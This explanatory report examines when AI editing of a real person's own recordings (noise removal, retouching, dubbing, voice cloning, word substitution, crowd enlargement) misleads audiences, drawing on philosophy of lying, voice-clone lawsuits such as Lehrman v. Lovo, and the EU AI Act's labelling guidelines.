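# Where AI enhancement of a real person's own media becomes deception

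## What enhancement changes in a recording, and what deception is

Enhancement is the editing of a genuine recording to improve how it looks, how it sounds or how many people it reaches. Press offices trimmed tape, filtered out hiss and airbrushed portraits long before artificial intelligence (AI). AI has made this work cheaper and made more kinds of edits possible. Software can now smooth a face across thousands of video frames, sharpen a blurred picture, replace one word in a spoken sentence or make an English speaker appear to speak fluent Spanish. An AI assistant with access to editing tools can do all of this from a one-line request. Some of these edits leave the audience with a true picture of what a public figure said and did, but others do not, and people disagree about which ones mislead.

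This report covers edits that people make to recordings of themselves, or that their staff make for them. Research on deepfakes mostly concerns putting one person's identity onto another, as in a face swap. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 academic papers. The definition covered this kind of identity change in 95.3% of the papers, but only 9.1% covered altering a person's own image while the person stays recognisable.

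In an invented example, a mayor gives a two-minute speech in English about housing at a thinly attended public meeting, and a colleague films it on a phone. The next day, the mayor's office uploads the file to an AI assistant and asks for six edits: remove the electrical hum, cut the hesitations, smooth the mayor's skin and tired eyes, dub the speech into Spanish in the mayor's own voice, change "we hope to build 500 homes" to "we will build 500 homes", and make the crowd bigger.

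### What the edits do to the signal

A digital recording is a list of measurements of the air pressure at the microphone, taken many thousands of times a second, and of the colour of each pixel in every frame. An edit can remove measurements, re-weight them (make some louder, brighter or redder relative to the rest) or add values that no microphone or camera measured. Most tools do more than one of these, and a button marked "enhance" may do any of them.

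Hum removal is the simplest case. Mains electricity alternates at 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in the United States and Canada, and a microphone near a cable picks it up as a steady low note. A filter turns down the narrow bands around that frequency and its multiples and leaves the rest of the sound nearly untouched. This destroys evidence that forensic analysts use but ordinary listeners don't. A power grid's frequency wobbles slightly as demand changes, and the pattern helps analysts check when and where someone made a recording. In *InterGridNet*, Korgialas, Tsingalis and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network that matched 92 of 100 test recordings to the right grid, although 60 of the 100 were recorded directly from the mains and only 40 with a microphone.

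Traffic noise and background chatter are harder to remove because they share frequencies with the voice. Conventional neural tools often compute a mask, which estimates how much of the sound is speech at each moment and frequency. The software then re-weights the recording by turning down the rest. *AuraSE* (2026) describes a later move towards generative models, which learn the patterns of clean speech and produce a new recording based on the noisy one. *Grounded Decoding for Autoregressive Speech Enhancement* (2026) explains that conventional methods generally keep the words but may leave noise behind or suppress weak speech. Generative models can replace an unclear stretch with fluent speech that nobody said, an error researchers call hallucination.

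*PASE* (Rong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested enhancement tools on 1,000 clean utterances mixed with noise that ranged from modest to louder than the voice. A speech recogniser got 14.4% of the words wrong on the untreated noisy audio and 21.3% wrong after treatment with Adobe's commercial Enhance Speech V2, even though an automatic quality score put Adobe's output above every other system's and above the clean originals. A conventional model cut the errors to 9.9%, and the team's own generative system cut them to 7.5%, so a tool can regenerate speech without garbling it. These are a machine's errors, not human listeners', and the noise was harsher than anything in the mayor's recording. On a test set with milder noise and no echo, Adobe's tool brought the speech sounds slightly closer to the clean original, but the voice's measured similarity to the clean speaker fell from 0.94 to 0.75,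 where 1 is a perfect match.

Colour correction multiplies the red, green and blue values across a picture, so a wall that looked orange under indoor light looks white. It adds nothing to what the camera measured, but extreme settings turn bright areas pure white and dark areas pure black, losing the detail there. The same adjustments can make a tired face look less grey.

Retouching includes adjustments like these and goes further. *From Retouched Images to Paired Videos* (Zeng, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists skin texture, facial tone and blemishes among the things users want improved. It also explains that video is harder to retouch than a photograph because a tool that treats each frame separately tends to make the face flicker. At 30 frames a second, the mayor's two-minute recording contains 3,600 frames, and the edit has to be consistent across all of them. Smoothing averages neighbouring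 pixels, which removes pores and fine lines. Removing a dark bag under an eye means adding skin that the camera did not record. *MoFRR* (2025) distinguishes these changes to texture from changes to structure, such as larger eyes or a thinner face, but a user who wants only smoother skin may get both. According to *BeautyGRPO* (2026), general image-editing models often alter the identity of a face and leave the skin looking oily or plastic.

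Commercial tools that cut hesitations remove material from the recording, deleting filler words and shortening silences automatically and uniformly. *Micro-Edits* (2026) accepts this for podcasts and social media but not for drama, where a silence can be expressive. Silences in a political speech may or may not be expressive. A pause before a difficult sentence could mean that the speaker lost their place in the notes or had second thoughts, and software that measures only the length of the pause treats both the same.

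Each cut also leaves a jump, where the speaker's head snaps from one position to another. Viewers can infer from a visible jump that something is missing, so editors like to hide it. *PodReels* (2023) zooms slightly at the join or covers it with the nearest shot of somebody else nodding or laughing, which moves a real reaction to a moment when it did not happen. Other tools fill the gap with generated footage that no camera recorded. *Qffusion* (2025) takes the frames just before and after the cut, computes a series of in-between positions for points on the face by taking weighted averages of their positions in those two frames, and generates a frame for each step in the series.

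Much the same technology can add words to a recording. In text-based video editing, the user changes the transcript and software generates matching mouth movements. Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video*, inserted random phrases into the sentence "I love the smell of X in the morning" and found no direct link between the length of the phrase and the quality of the result. Some early systems needed hours of footage of the speaker. *Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting* (2020) reduced that to two or three minutes, about the length of the mayor's speech, and *Context-Aware Talking-Head Video Editing* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reduced it to a few seconds.

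Generative upscaling, which enlarges and sharpens a low-resolution picture, is the easiest edit to misunderstand. Many different sharp images shrink to the same blurred one, so the blurred one is not enough to identify the real one. Older software in effect averages the candidates, as *Hallucination Score* (2025) explains, which makes the result soft. If half the plausible sharp versions of a face have a mole, the average shows a faint smudge. A generative model instead produces one crisp version, with or without the mole. It can change the wording on a sign or turn a face into somebody else's. Its output can match every pixel the camera recorded and still be wrong, because the wrong face can shrink to the same blur as the right one. Quality scores based only on the finished picture miss this error because the wrong face can still be sharp. The test in *VHA* (2026) does better by asking the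 same questions about the upscaled image and the true high-resolution original and comparing the answers, but somebody with only a blurry phone video has no such original.

This filling-in is called generative reconstruction. *AI Enhancement Isn't Assistance—It's Reconstruction*, by anlen and Cizek, describes a security-camera frame with only a few dozen pixels for a face forty feet away, from which a tool may produce eyelashes and a sharper jaw. Eric Yang, who runs the upscaling company Topaz Labs, told anlen and Cizek that enhancement synthesises detail rather than finding it. In January 2026, an enhanced still from blurry footage of a shooting in Minneapolis led some viewers to mistake the phone in Alex Pretti's hand for a gun.

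Dubbing invents more than any other edit discussed so far. Software translates the speech, speaks the translation in a voice clone (synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice) and redraws the lips to match. The kind of system described in *DiFlowDubber* (2026) uses the subtitle text, a sample of the person's speech and the video, which guides timing and emotion. Cloning once required a lot of recorded speech, but *JUST-DUB-IT* (2026) describes the shift to "zero-shot" models, which can imitate a voice that wasn't in their training data. The software generates every sound on the dubbed track, taking the character of the voice from the original recording.

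The lips pose a separate problem. *VidDub* (2026) aims to match them to the new speech while "preserving the speaker identity, head pose, and background". But nobody filmed the mayor saying these sentences in Spanish, so there is no true picture to aim at, and *TBDub* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition of the task. Earlier systems commonly redrew only the lower face. *TBDub*'s system works on the whole frame, which helps with turned heads and hands in front of the mouth, but it also lets the generator change skin texture, face shape, eyes and hair. The paper treats such changes as faults to suppress, but when suppression fails, the dub retouches the speaker's face without anyone having asked for it.

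Enlarging a crowd needs little explanation. An image generator paints in people who were not there.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Knowing whether an edit removes or invents material is not enough to tell whether it deceives. Generated frames that smooth the join between two clips may mislead nobody, while a cut can reverse what a speaker meant without inventing anything. Philosophy is the place to start in working out whether an edit deceives.

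*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (James Mahon, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the four conditions of the traditional definition of lying. A liar makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it. A statement that turns out to be true can still be a lie. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner lies to his guards by inventing a hiding place for his comrade, and the comrade happens to be there. In this literature, a statement requires conventional signs, such as words or a nod, so someone who wears a wig, fakes a smile or affects a limp isn't lying. By the same reasoning, editing a recording to smooth someone's skin or enlarge a crowd could not be a lie.

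The altered pledge could be one, but not necessarily about housing. If the mayor now fully intends to build all 500 homes, "we will build 500 homes" is a sincere statement about housing. Viewers of the edited video would still falsely believe that the mayor said it at the meeting.

People can mislead without saying anything false. Marsili and Löhr, in *Saying, Commitment, and the Lying–Misleading Distinction*, describe the traditional view that a liar says something he believes to be false, whereas someone who merely misleads implies it. In their example, a dying woman asks a doctor about her son. The doctor saw him well yesterday but knows that he has since been killed. The doctor would be lying if he said "He's fine," but only misleading her if he said "I saw him yesterday and he was fine," though he hopes to produce the same false belief. According to Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What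 is Said*, people dispute whether misleading is morally any better than lying, but all sides agree that the two differ. Selective cutting of a video is like the doctor's second answer, since every word in it is real.

Philosophers are less settled on whether a picture can lie. In August 1997 the British newspaper *The Mirror* printed a photograph of Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed, altered to change the way Fayed was facing so that the two seemed about to kiss. *How pictures can lie* (Viebahn, 2019) argues that this was a lie in the strict sense. Someone who only misleads can later say "I never claimed that", but the newspaper could not, because printing the picture committed it to the two having faced each other. Viebahn defines lying as committing oneself to something one believes to be false, with or without words. *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies* (Viebahn and Wiegmann,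 2023) put cases to 623 people, whose answers suggested that ordinary usage does allow for lying with pictures. This is evidence about how people use the word "lie", and it leaves open what a given picture commits its publisher to. A mayor's office that publishes a wide shot of a packed hall plausibly commits itself to the hall having been packed, but it is much less clear that a picture of the mayor without eye bags commits anyone to the mayor being well rested.

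On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. A person can deceive without making a statement, for example by wearing a wedding ring to seem married, or, in one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, by making a true statement in a fake accent. Deceiving, unlike lying, has to succeed, so if nobody believes the crowd was bigger, the mayor's office has only tried to deceive.

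One proposed amendment, from the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, counts it as deception to prevent someone from acquiring a true belief, for instance by hiding a section of the newspaper. Mahon replies that this leaves the person ignorant rather than mistaken. If Mahon is right, smoothing the join after cutting the mayor's pauses matters more than the cutting, because an invisible join may leave viewers believing that the mayor did not hesitate at that point, while a visible jump cut only leaves them ignorant of how the mayor hesitated.

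The dispute over intent is harder to resolve. Many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional, and they use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not. Others, including Chisholm and Feehan, think deception can be unintentional. In *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, Krstić (2024) takes a position in between, that behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, whatever the person intends. A practice's function is what it did in the past that explains why it persists. For example, some female fireflies copy the mating flash of another genus and eat the males it attracts. They don't intend to change anyone's beliefs, but the flash brings them food only because it misleads. Krstić's human example is a middle-aged television host who wears make-up to look younger because the job seems to demand it. The host may never think of this as misleading,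 but Krstić counts it as deception because the make-up works by giving viewers a wrong idea of the host's age.

The argument may be circular. The make-up case supports the theory only if one already counts it as deception, and the theory is the main reason for counting it. Krstić answers that rival theories of animal deception classify the case in the same way. That will persuade people who think a theory developed for animals such as fireflies should also apply to people such as television hosts, but this is a large part of what is in dispute. The account also counts red lipstick as deception, as Krstić accepts, and such a wide category is not much help in telling an acceptable edit from an unacceptable one. Hardman (2023), in *Unintentional deception still deceives*, also defends a definition that does not require intent, for use in clinical practice.

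Edits are clearer to sort with two terms, "deception" for intentional cases and "misleading" for any edit that leaves viewers with a false belief. An edit's effect quite often differs from what its maker intended. For example, if a dubbing tool thins the mayor's face as a side effect, viewers may form a false belief that nobody planned.

### What viewers may come to believe

A recording of a speech can give viewers true or false beliefs about four things: what the speaker said; how the speaker said it, including the pace and confidence; what kind of person the speaker is, for example young, healthy or fluent; and whether the event happened as shown, in that place and before that audience. These beliefs depend on one another, because viewers judge fluency partly from delivery, and health from the voice as well as the face.

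Beliefs about the event depend on the caption as much as on the picture. In *How to Do Things with Pictures*, Mitchell discusses the idea that a caption works like a name and a picture like a description, so that together they can be true or false, as a sentence can. The caption may be the false part, as when Hippolyte Bayard, in the early days of photography, presented a photograph of himself as that of a drowned man. In the example of the enlarged crowd, the picture is the false part, and the caption "The mayor speaks at Tuesday's housing meeting" would be accurate.

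| Request | What it does to the recording | Beliefs it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hum | Turns down a few narrow bands of sound | None of the four with a simple filter; the words and the voice if a generative tool remakes the speech |
| Cut the hesitations | Removes time; may add invented frames at the joins | Delivery, and through it the mayor's fluency |
| Smooth skin and tired eyes | Removes texture and invents some skin | What the mayor is like: age, health, tiredness |
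| Dub into Spanish | Invents the voice track and the mouth | Words, delivery, whether the mayor speaks Spanish, and which language the meeting heard |
| "Hope to" becomes "will" | Removes two words and invents one | Words, how firmly the mayor spoke, and whether the mayor made a promise that day |
| Enlarge the crowd | Invents people | The event, and indirectly the mayor's popularity |

Some of the entries are harder to classify than they look. Cutting hesitations belongs under delivery as long as the software removes only "um" and "er". If it also removes "I think", it may delete a real qualification rather than a verbal tic, and the edit then changes the words. The dub can change the pledge even if nobody asks for that. The natural Spanish for "we hope to build" is *esperamos construir*, but *esperar* can mean "hope" or "expect", so a Spanish-speaking viewer may hear something firmer than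 the mayor said.

The table is also not a ranking, because one belief about a promise of 500 homes may matter more to a voter than several about a voice. And an edit affects only viewers who would otherwise take the recording at face value. A long-time resident who knows that the mayor speaks no Spanish will recognize the dub, while someone who moved to the town last month may not.

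## The view that the speaker's consent is enough

The mayor in the earlier example approved all six edits, and some people think that consent is enough to make them acceptable. In their view, a person's face and voice belong to that person, and someone who edits their own video to look rested or sound fluent is making much the same choice as someone who dyes their hair.

Public figures have always had this kind of help. Speechwriters supply lines the speaker would never have thought of, make-up artists hide tiredness, and a minister who stumbles while recording a message does another take. People accept this largely because the speaker takes responsibility for the result. If an aide wrote "we will build 500 homes" and the mayor read it out, the promise would be the mayor's, and voters could complain to the mayor if the homes were not built. A defender of the consent view can argue that the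 mayor also makes a promise by approving an AI-edited clip for release, even if the mayor said something different at the meeting where it was recorded.

The language of ownership comes mostly from people fighting unauthorised copies. Representative Salazar, the House sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, a proposed US law on digital copies, says "you own your identity" in Ripon Advance's *Updated NO FAKES Act proposed by Salazar, Blackburn*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, its Senate sponsor, objects to scammers exploiting "someone's voice and visual likeness without permission" in her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, made consent and pay its main demands on AI in its 2023 strike. Voice-cloning companies also appeal to permission. When two actors accused the company Lovo of selling copies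 of their voices, Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned".

The legislators and the union claim only that copying people without permission is wrong. That doesn't establish that permission is enough, but there are decent arguments for that view. One is accountability. Another is that a company can check permission. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, asks customers who want its most faithful kind of clone to read a text aloud to show that the voice is their own, but it has no way of knowing whether a housing meeting was full. A third is that if permission is not enough, somebody other than the speaker has to decide how much help is too much, and those limits could fall hardest on people who are ill or disabled.

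### What the speaker has to agree to

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. In 2019 and 2020, customers using screen names on the freelance marketplace Fiverr hired them to record scripts. Sage's customer said the scripts were internal tests for radio advertisements. Lehrman's customer promised that the recordings were for academic research only and confirmed, when asked, that nobody would reuse them in a different order. Sage earned $400 and Lehrman $1,200. In July 2023 they heard a podcast partly narrated by what sounded like Lehrman's voice. According to their complaint, both customers worked for Lovo, which was selling clones of the two voices to its subscribers under the names "Sally Coleman" and "Kyle Snow".

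In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken decided which of the plaintiffs' claims could go ahead. A court at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is about what the law protects rather than what Lovo did.

| Claim | Outcome | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | The chat messages plausibly formed a written contract limiting what Lovo could do with the recordings |
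| New York Civil Rights Law, which requires written consent for commercial use of a living person's voice | Goes ahead | "Voice" includes a recognisable digital copy, and an invented name does not change that |
| New York consumer protection law | Goes ahead | Lovo allegedly promised subscribers full commercial rights that it did not have |
| Copyright: playing Sage's own recording in promotions | Goes ahead | Lovo copied the actual sounds, and Fiverr's basic licence did not cover promotion |
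| Copyright: training the software | Dismissed, with leave to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright: speech from the clones, including speech that customers generated | Dismissed | US copyright in a recording does not stop others from making new sounds that imitate it, and nobody can copyright a voice as such |
| Federal trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The voices were the product the actors sold, not a sign of who had made it |
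| Federal false advertising law | Dismissed | Lovo advertised the voices as clones, and this law does not reach false claims about licensing |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim and identified no loss that New York law compensates in fraud cases |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces these claims |

Most of the surviving claims concern the limits of what the speakers had permitted. Lehrman and Sage agreed to sell recordings of their voices, but they set conditions on the sale. Lovo's co-founder described a product that could make a cloned voice say anything, "even if that person has never actually said that before". Oetken thought that taking someone's identity this way might be worse than older methods, because a short sample could allegedly produce a clone able to say anything for ever.

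The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. Oetken paused the case in May 2026 after Lovo filed for bankruptcy, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The pause came less than three weeks before a hearing on another motion to dismiss, so the allegations have not gone to trial.

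Courts elsewhere have also read permissions narrowly. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor surnamed Yin, whose recordings a media company had given to a software firm to build a synthetic voice. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that this gave it no right to authorise a copy of Yin's voice, and it awarded Yin 250,000 yuan. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to the actor who dubs Bruce Willis in German, for using an AI imitation of the actor's voice in two videos. The sum was the licence fee the YouTuber should have paid. Such damages fairly reflect the actor's loss from the unpaid use of a valuable voice, but they do not take into account the people who watched the videos.

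General consent therefore covers very little. Someone who agrees to a recording has not agreed to a clone, and someone who agrees to a clone for one purpose has not agreed to others. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, as introduced in May, would write some of this into federal law by requiring a licence for a digital replica to have a signature and a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". Its definition of a replica includes genuine recordings if someone has materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance or appearance, but excludes remixing and remastering that the copyright holder has authorised. Under that definition, removing the hum from the mayor's speech would almost certainly not create a replica, but the Spanish dub might.

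New words are the hardest thing for consent to cover, because a description of intended uses doesn't specify what will be said. A mayor could license a clone for "messages to residents" and later discover that it had been used to announce a tax rise. Under the bill, an "authorized representative" could also sign the licence, so the mayor might never have read it. This matters a good deal for the accountability argument, because the comparison with speechwriters works only if the speaker sees the words before the public does.

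Translation raises a related difficulty, because speakers may be unable to check what they have consented to. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television contract generally requires an actor's consent before a studio digitally alters a performance, but it makes exceptions for cosmetic changes, noise reduction and adjusting the lips and voice to a foreign language. The last exception is reasonable for a film, where the actor has agreed to play a scripted part and the dub follows the script. A politician's remarks at a public meeting have no such script, and a mayor who speaks no Spanish can approve a Spanish version in the mayor's own voice without knowing whether "hope to build" has been translated as "expect to build".

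The bill would limit a licence from a living adult to ten years and would stop people from signing away the right itself during their lifetime. Oetken's opinion suggests why such limits might be needed, since consent that never expires can bind people who had no part in it. The Cousteau Society, to which the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau had assigned his intellectual property, successfully brought trademark claims against his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her own business.

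The right to withdraw consent is less well protected. Under the bill as introduced, a replica made under a licence could stay in use on the same terms after the licence ended. Even when a company agrees to remove a clone, the removal can be disputed. Lovo said that it had taken the clones Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman off its platform, but the actors allege that both remained available. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 video game contract goes further in one respect, by letting performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. The nearest equivalent for a politician would be a right to stop staff from making new clips with the clone after the politician changes their mind or leaves office.

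The bill has stalled. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate with a replacement text. It would require online platforms to take down replicas that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On September 30, Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz raised concerns about free speech, including what would happen to satire and to the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposes the bill. Its writer Katharine Trendacosta argues in *Tell Congress* (2026) that the bill would add a layer of internet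 censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

Tennessee already has a consent-based law, the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), in force since July 2024. It added the voice to the state's existing protection of a person's name and likeness, and it covers simulations of a voice as well as recordings. It also allows lawsuits against companies whose tools exist mainly to copy people without authorisation. A Tennessee singer can use the Act to stop an unauthorised clone, but it gives no remedy to a voter who believes something false because of a clone the singer approved.

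### Authorised voices and what listeners knew

The argument from consent is strongest in the case of Jennifer Wexton, a Democratic member of Congress from Virginia who had progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that made speech difficult. In May 2024 she began addressing the House of Representatives through an ordinary text-to-speech app and told colleagues she was using it, in remarks that the public radio station WFDD broadcast. ElevenLabs then offered to make a voice that sounded like her rather than a robot, and her staff sent the company more than an hour of old speeches and appearances. Wexton approved this, according to TechRadar's *A US Congresswoman lost her voice to disease*.

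In July 2024 Wexton used the clone for a speech on the House floor. Near the start, Wexton explained that the disease had "robbed me of my ability to use my full voice" (quoted in Gainor and Talbot, *Wexton makes history as first member to use AI voice*). Wexton also referred to "this very impressive AI recreation of my voice" (Michigan Public, 2024). Colleagues had heard the robotic app for two months and could see Wexton in the room, so probably no one in that audience formed a false belief. The clone also restored something that illness had taken away, and European Union law makes some allowance for assistive uses like this one.

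Imran Khan's case depended much more on trust. Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, was in prison in December 2023 when his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf, held an online rally. The party played a speech of about four minutes in a clone of Khan's voice, made with ElevenLabs software, over old footage and photographs. The party said Khan had sent notes out through his lawyers and it had turned them into a speech in his style. A caption shown at intervals identified the audio as an AI voice based on Khan's notes.

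The caption was accurate about the voice and fairly candid about the words, but viewers could not tell which sentences came from Khan and which from a party official. They also had only the party's word that Khan had agreed to any of it. Some of this is true of any message a prisoner sends through a lawyer. But readers can see that a written statement was issued on someone's behalf, whereas a familiar voice makes it easy to forget the go-between. This is a problem for the view that consent makes a clone acceptable, because listeners have little means of checking whether the speaker consented.

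Melania Trump had no such obstacle to speaking. In May 2025 she released an audiobook of her memoir, *Melania*, about seven hours long and read by an ElevenLabs clone of her voice. Her announcement presented the AI narration as a selling point, and the sales page explained that the replica had been made under her direction. Buyers therefore knew what the product was before paying for it. Anyone who wanted to hear her actually reading, with whatever hesitation or feeling that might have brought, could decide not to buy.

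In all three cases, listeners learned from the speech itself, a caption or the seller's description that the voice was synthetic. The cases are therefore weaker support for the consent view than they first appear, because it is hard to tell how much of their acceptability comes from the speaker's permission and how much from the audience's knowledge.

YouTube altered some Shorts, its brief vertical videos, without asking the creators or telling viewers. In the summer of 2025, some creators noticed that their skin looked smoother, edges looked sharper and their hair looked strange. The musicians Rick Beato and Rhett Shull were among those who complained publicly. YouTube's creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, then confirmed that the company was running an experiment on some Shorts, using machine learning to reduce blur and noise during processing. He compared this to what a phone does when it records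 and said that no generative AI was involved.

The consent view explains quite well why creators were angry. Shull worried that viewers would think Shull had used AI on the videos, and that this would damage their trust. YouTube had changed how creators presented themselves, and the creators had to answer for it. A phone's processing may be just as heavy, but the owner chose the phone and sees the picture before posting it.

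### The audience's side of it

If YouTube had asked first and every creator had agreed to the same processing of their videos, the creators would have no complaint. Viewers would still see the same smoothed faces and draw the same conclusions from them. The creators' consent would not affect whether those conclusions were true, because that depends on the face and the edit.

Consent addresses the wrong done to the person copied, which is what likeness laws are for, but it doesn't prevent the audience from being deceived. As introduced, the NO FAKES bill exempts some documentaries that use a replica without permission, unless the replica creates a "false impression" that the recording is authentic. With a licence, the same replica could create the same false impression and nobody would be liable under the bill. Oetken quotes earlier decisions that confine New York's Civil Rights Law to "nonconsensual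 commercial appropriations" of a person's identity. The Lovo case does involve alleged deception of the public, but the people allegedly deceived were subscribers who thought they were buying full rights. The podcast's listeners, some of whom may have taken Kyle Snow for a human narrator, had no claim before the court.

In the mayor's case, a rule based only on the speaker's consent would treat six quite different requests the same way. It would allow both removing the hum and enlarging the crowd, because the mayor agreed to both. The mayor's consent also does not cover other people in the recording. If an editor hides a cut with a shot of a resident nodding, the resident, who was never asked, appears to agree with a sentence they may have disliked.

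Accountability gives the view some support in the case of the altered pledge, but not enough to justify it. Changing "hope to" to "will" publicly commits the mayor to building 500 homes, and residents can hold the mayor to that. But suppose the mayor said "we will build 500 homes" at the meeting, reconsidered overnight and had the recording changed to "we hope to". The mayor consents just as fully to this edit, which removes the promise that residents would have held the mayor to. Accountability also requires that somebody finds out about the edit. If nobody notices that the crowd was painted in, the mayor never has to answer for it.

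A better defence of the consent view is that people who already expect a performance to be assisted may not form a false belief. Few people watching a televised address think that the president wrote every word or is wearing no makeup. If viewers allow for this sort of help, a speaker who uses it does not wrong them, and requiring an announcement each time would be as pointless as requiring a caption to disclose the makeup.

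That is a good reason not to object to a lot of ordinary editing. But the expectation depends on the kind of recording. People expect polish in a campaign film and much less of it in a phone video of a public meeting, which they may watch because it looks unpolished. The mayor's office would be benefiting from the trust people place in phone videos while justifying its edits by what is normal in campaign films.

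The expectation also takes time to form. Audiences have had generations to get used to stage make-up. Even Beato and Shull, who make videos for a living, took some time to work out what had happened to their own faces. People also learn at different rates. New York's mayor, Eric Adams, used cloned-voice calls in languages he did not speak, and some were presumably intended for recent immigrants, who had had less time to learn what to expect.

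Even a well-informed viewer usually knows only that politicians get help, not what help this politician got. Knowing that might lead the viewer to doubt slightly that the politician is as rested as they look, but it gives no reason to doubt that the politician said a particular word or that the people shown in a hall were there. Similarly, a candidate who misrepresents their own record cannot excuse this by saying that everyone expects politicians to exaggerate.

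One way to check whether the expectation exists is to ask how viewers would react if they learned of the edit. Most residents would not care that someone had filtered out the hum. Many would probably not mind the smoother skin, though some might, particularly if the mayor's health had become an issue in the town. Residents who learned that the hall had been nearly empty would have good reason to feel cheated, and hearing that the mayor had approved the added crowd would hardly make them feel better.

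## The view that only a change of meaning counts

Residents who wouldn't mind an editor removing a hum from a recording but would resent one adding a crowd are judging each edit by its effect on the message. Some people think this is the only test that matters. In their view, an edit is harmless if viewers take the same message from it as they would have taken from the raw recording, whether the editor used AI, Photoshop or scissors.

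The best argument for ignoring which tool made an edit is that plenty of misleading edits don't need AI. James Talarico, who ran for the US Senate in Texas in 2026, had compared the southern border to a porch that should have a "giant welcome mat" but also a lock. According to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), critics including his opponent Ken Paxton often quoted the mat and left out the lock. Anyone can make such a cut with the free software on a phone. A rule aimed only at AI would allow that cut but restrict a filter that uses a neural network to remove hum.

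The European Commission, the Indian government and the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) have each turned this idea into a written test. All three allow the removal of background hum and object to invented crowds, but they differ over cloned voices and dubbing, and none is very clear about changes to faces.

### The European Union's guidelines

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies an AI system (the "provider") to put a machine-readable mark in whatever the system generates or manipulates. Anyone who uses the system professionally (a "deployer") must tell the audience when the result is a deep fake. The mayor's office would be a deployer. People must be able to see or hear its label without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough.

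The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) contains guidelines on the scope of each duty. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Providers need not mark standard editing, which the Commission describes as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Editing stops being standard when it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Commission also exempts systems that do not substantially alter the material they receive or its semantics. That exemption also depends on meaning, style and intent, assessed case by case. If one tool makes both small and large changes, the provider can leave the small ones unmarked. If an assistant removed the hum from one copy of the mayor's speech and enlarged the crowd in another, only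 the second copy would need a mark.

People will probably rely more on the examples than on these definitions, and the European Commission changed many of the examples after consulting the public. The table compares the final list with its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published on May 8.

| Edit | May draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Translating text | Mark | Exempt |
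| Summarising text | Mark | Mark |
| Turning black-and-white pictures into colour | Mark | Exempt |
| Blurring faces or obscuring backgrounds | Mark | Exempt |
| Adding objects to a picture | Mark | Mark if it changes meaning and substance |
| Extreme changes to light and colour | Mark | Mark if they change meaning, intent and messaging |
| Altering body shape or skin colour | Mark | Mark |
| Replacing a face or modifying it substantially | Not listed | Mark |
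| Realistic speech in a specific person's voice | Not listed | Mark |
| Synthetic voices that help people with disabilities to communicate | Exempt | Exempt |

Most of the changes bring the guidelines closer to a test of meaning alone. In May, turning a grey sky blue required a mark, but under the July text that depends on how the new sky affects the message. Such a test is sensible for blurred faces, which protect bystanders and don't mislead anyone about what a speaker said.

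Colourising is harder to justify as standard editing. Software that colourises an old black-and-white film of the mayor has to guess the colour of the mayor's tie, so it generates something new. The Commission also exempts "pixel filling" for clarity and automatic transition clips, which seem to include the invented frames that hide a cut. It presumably thinks these additions rarely change the meaning. But a blurry phone video has no sharp original to check against, so if an upscaler makes a bystander look like somebody else, neither the provider nor the mayor's office can tell that the meaning has changed.

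The EU's duty to label depends on its definition of a deep fake. The content must appreciably resemble a person or other living thing, object, place or event that exists or plausibly could exist, and it must falsely appear to somebody to be "authentic or truthful". The Commission takes truthfulness to mean that the facts shown are correct, and authenticity to mean that the content's source and the way it was made are what they seem to be. A cloned voice reading an accurate statement is truthful but not authentic. Because only one of the two appearances has to be false, the duty covers some edits that leave the message unchanged.

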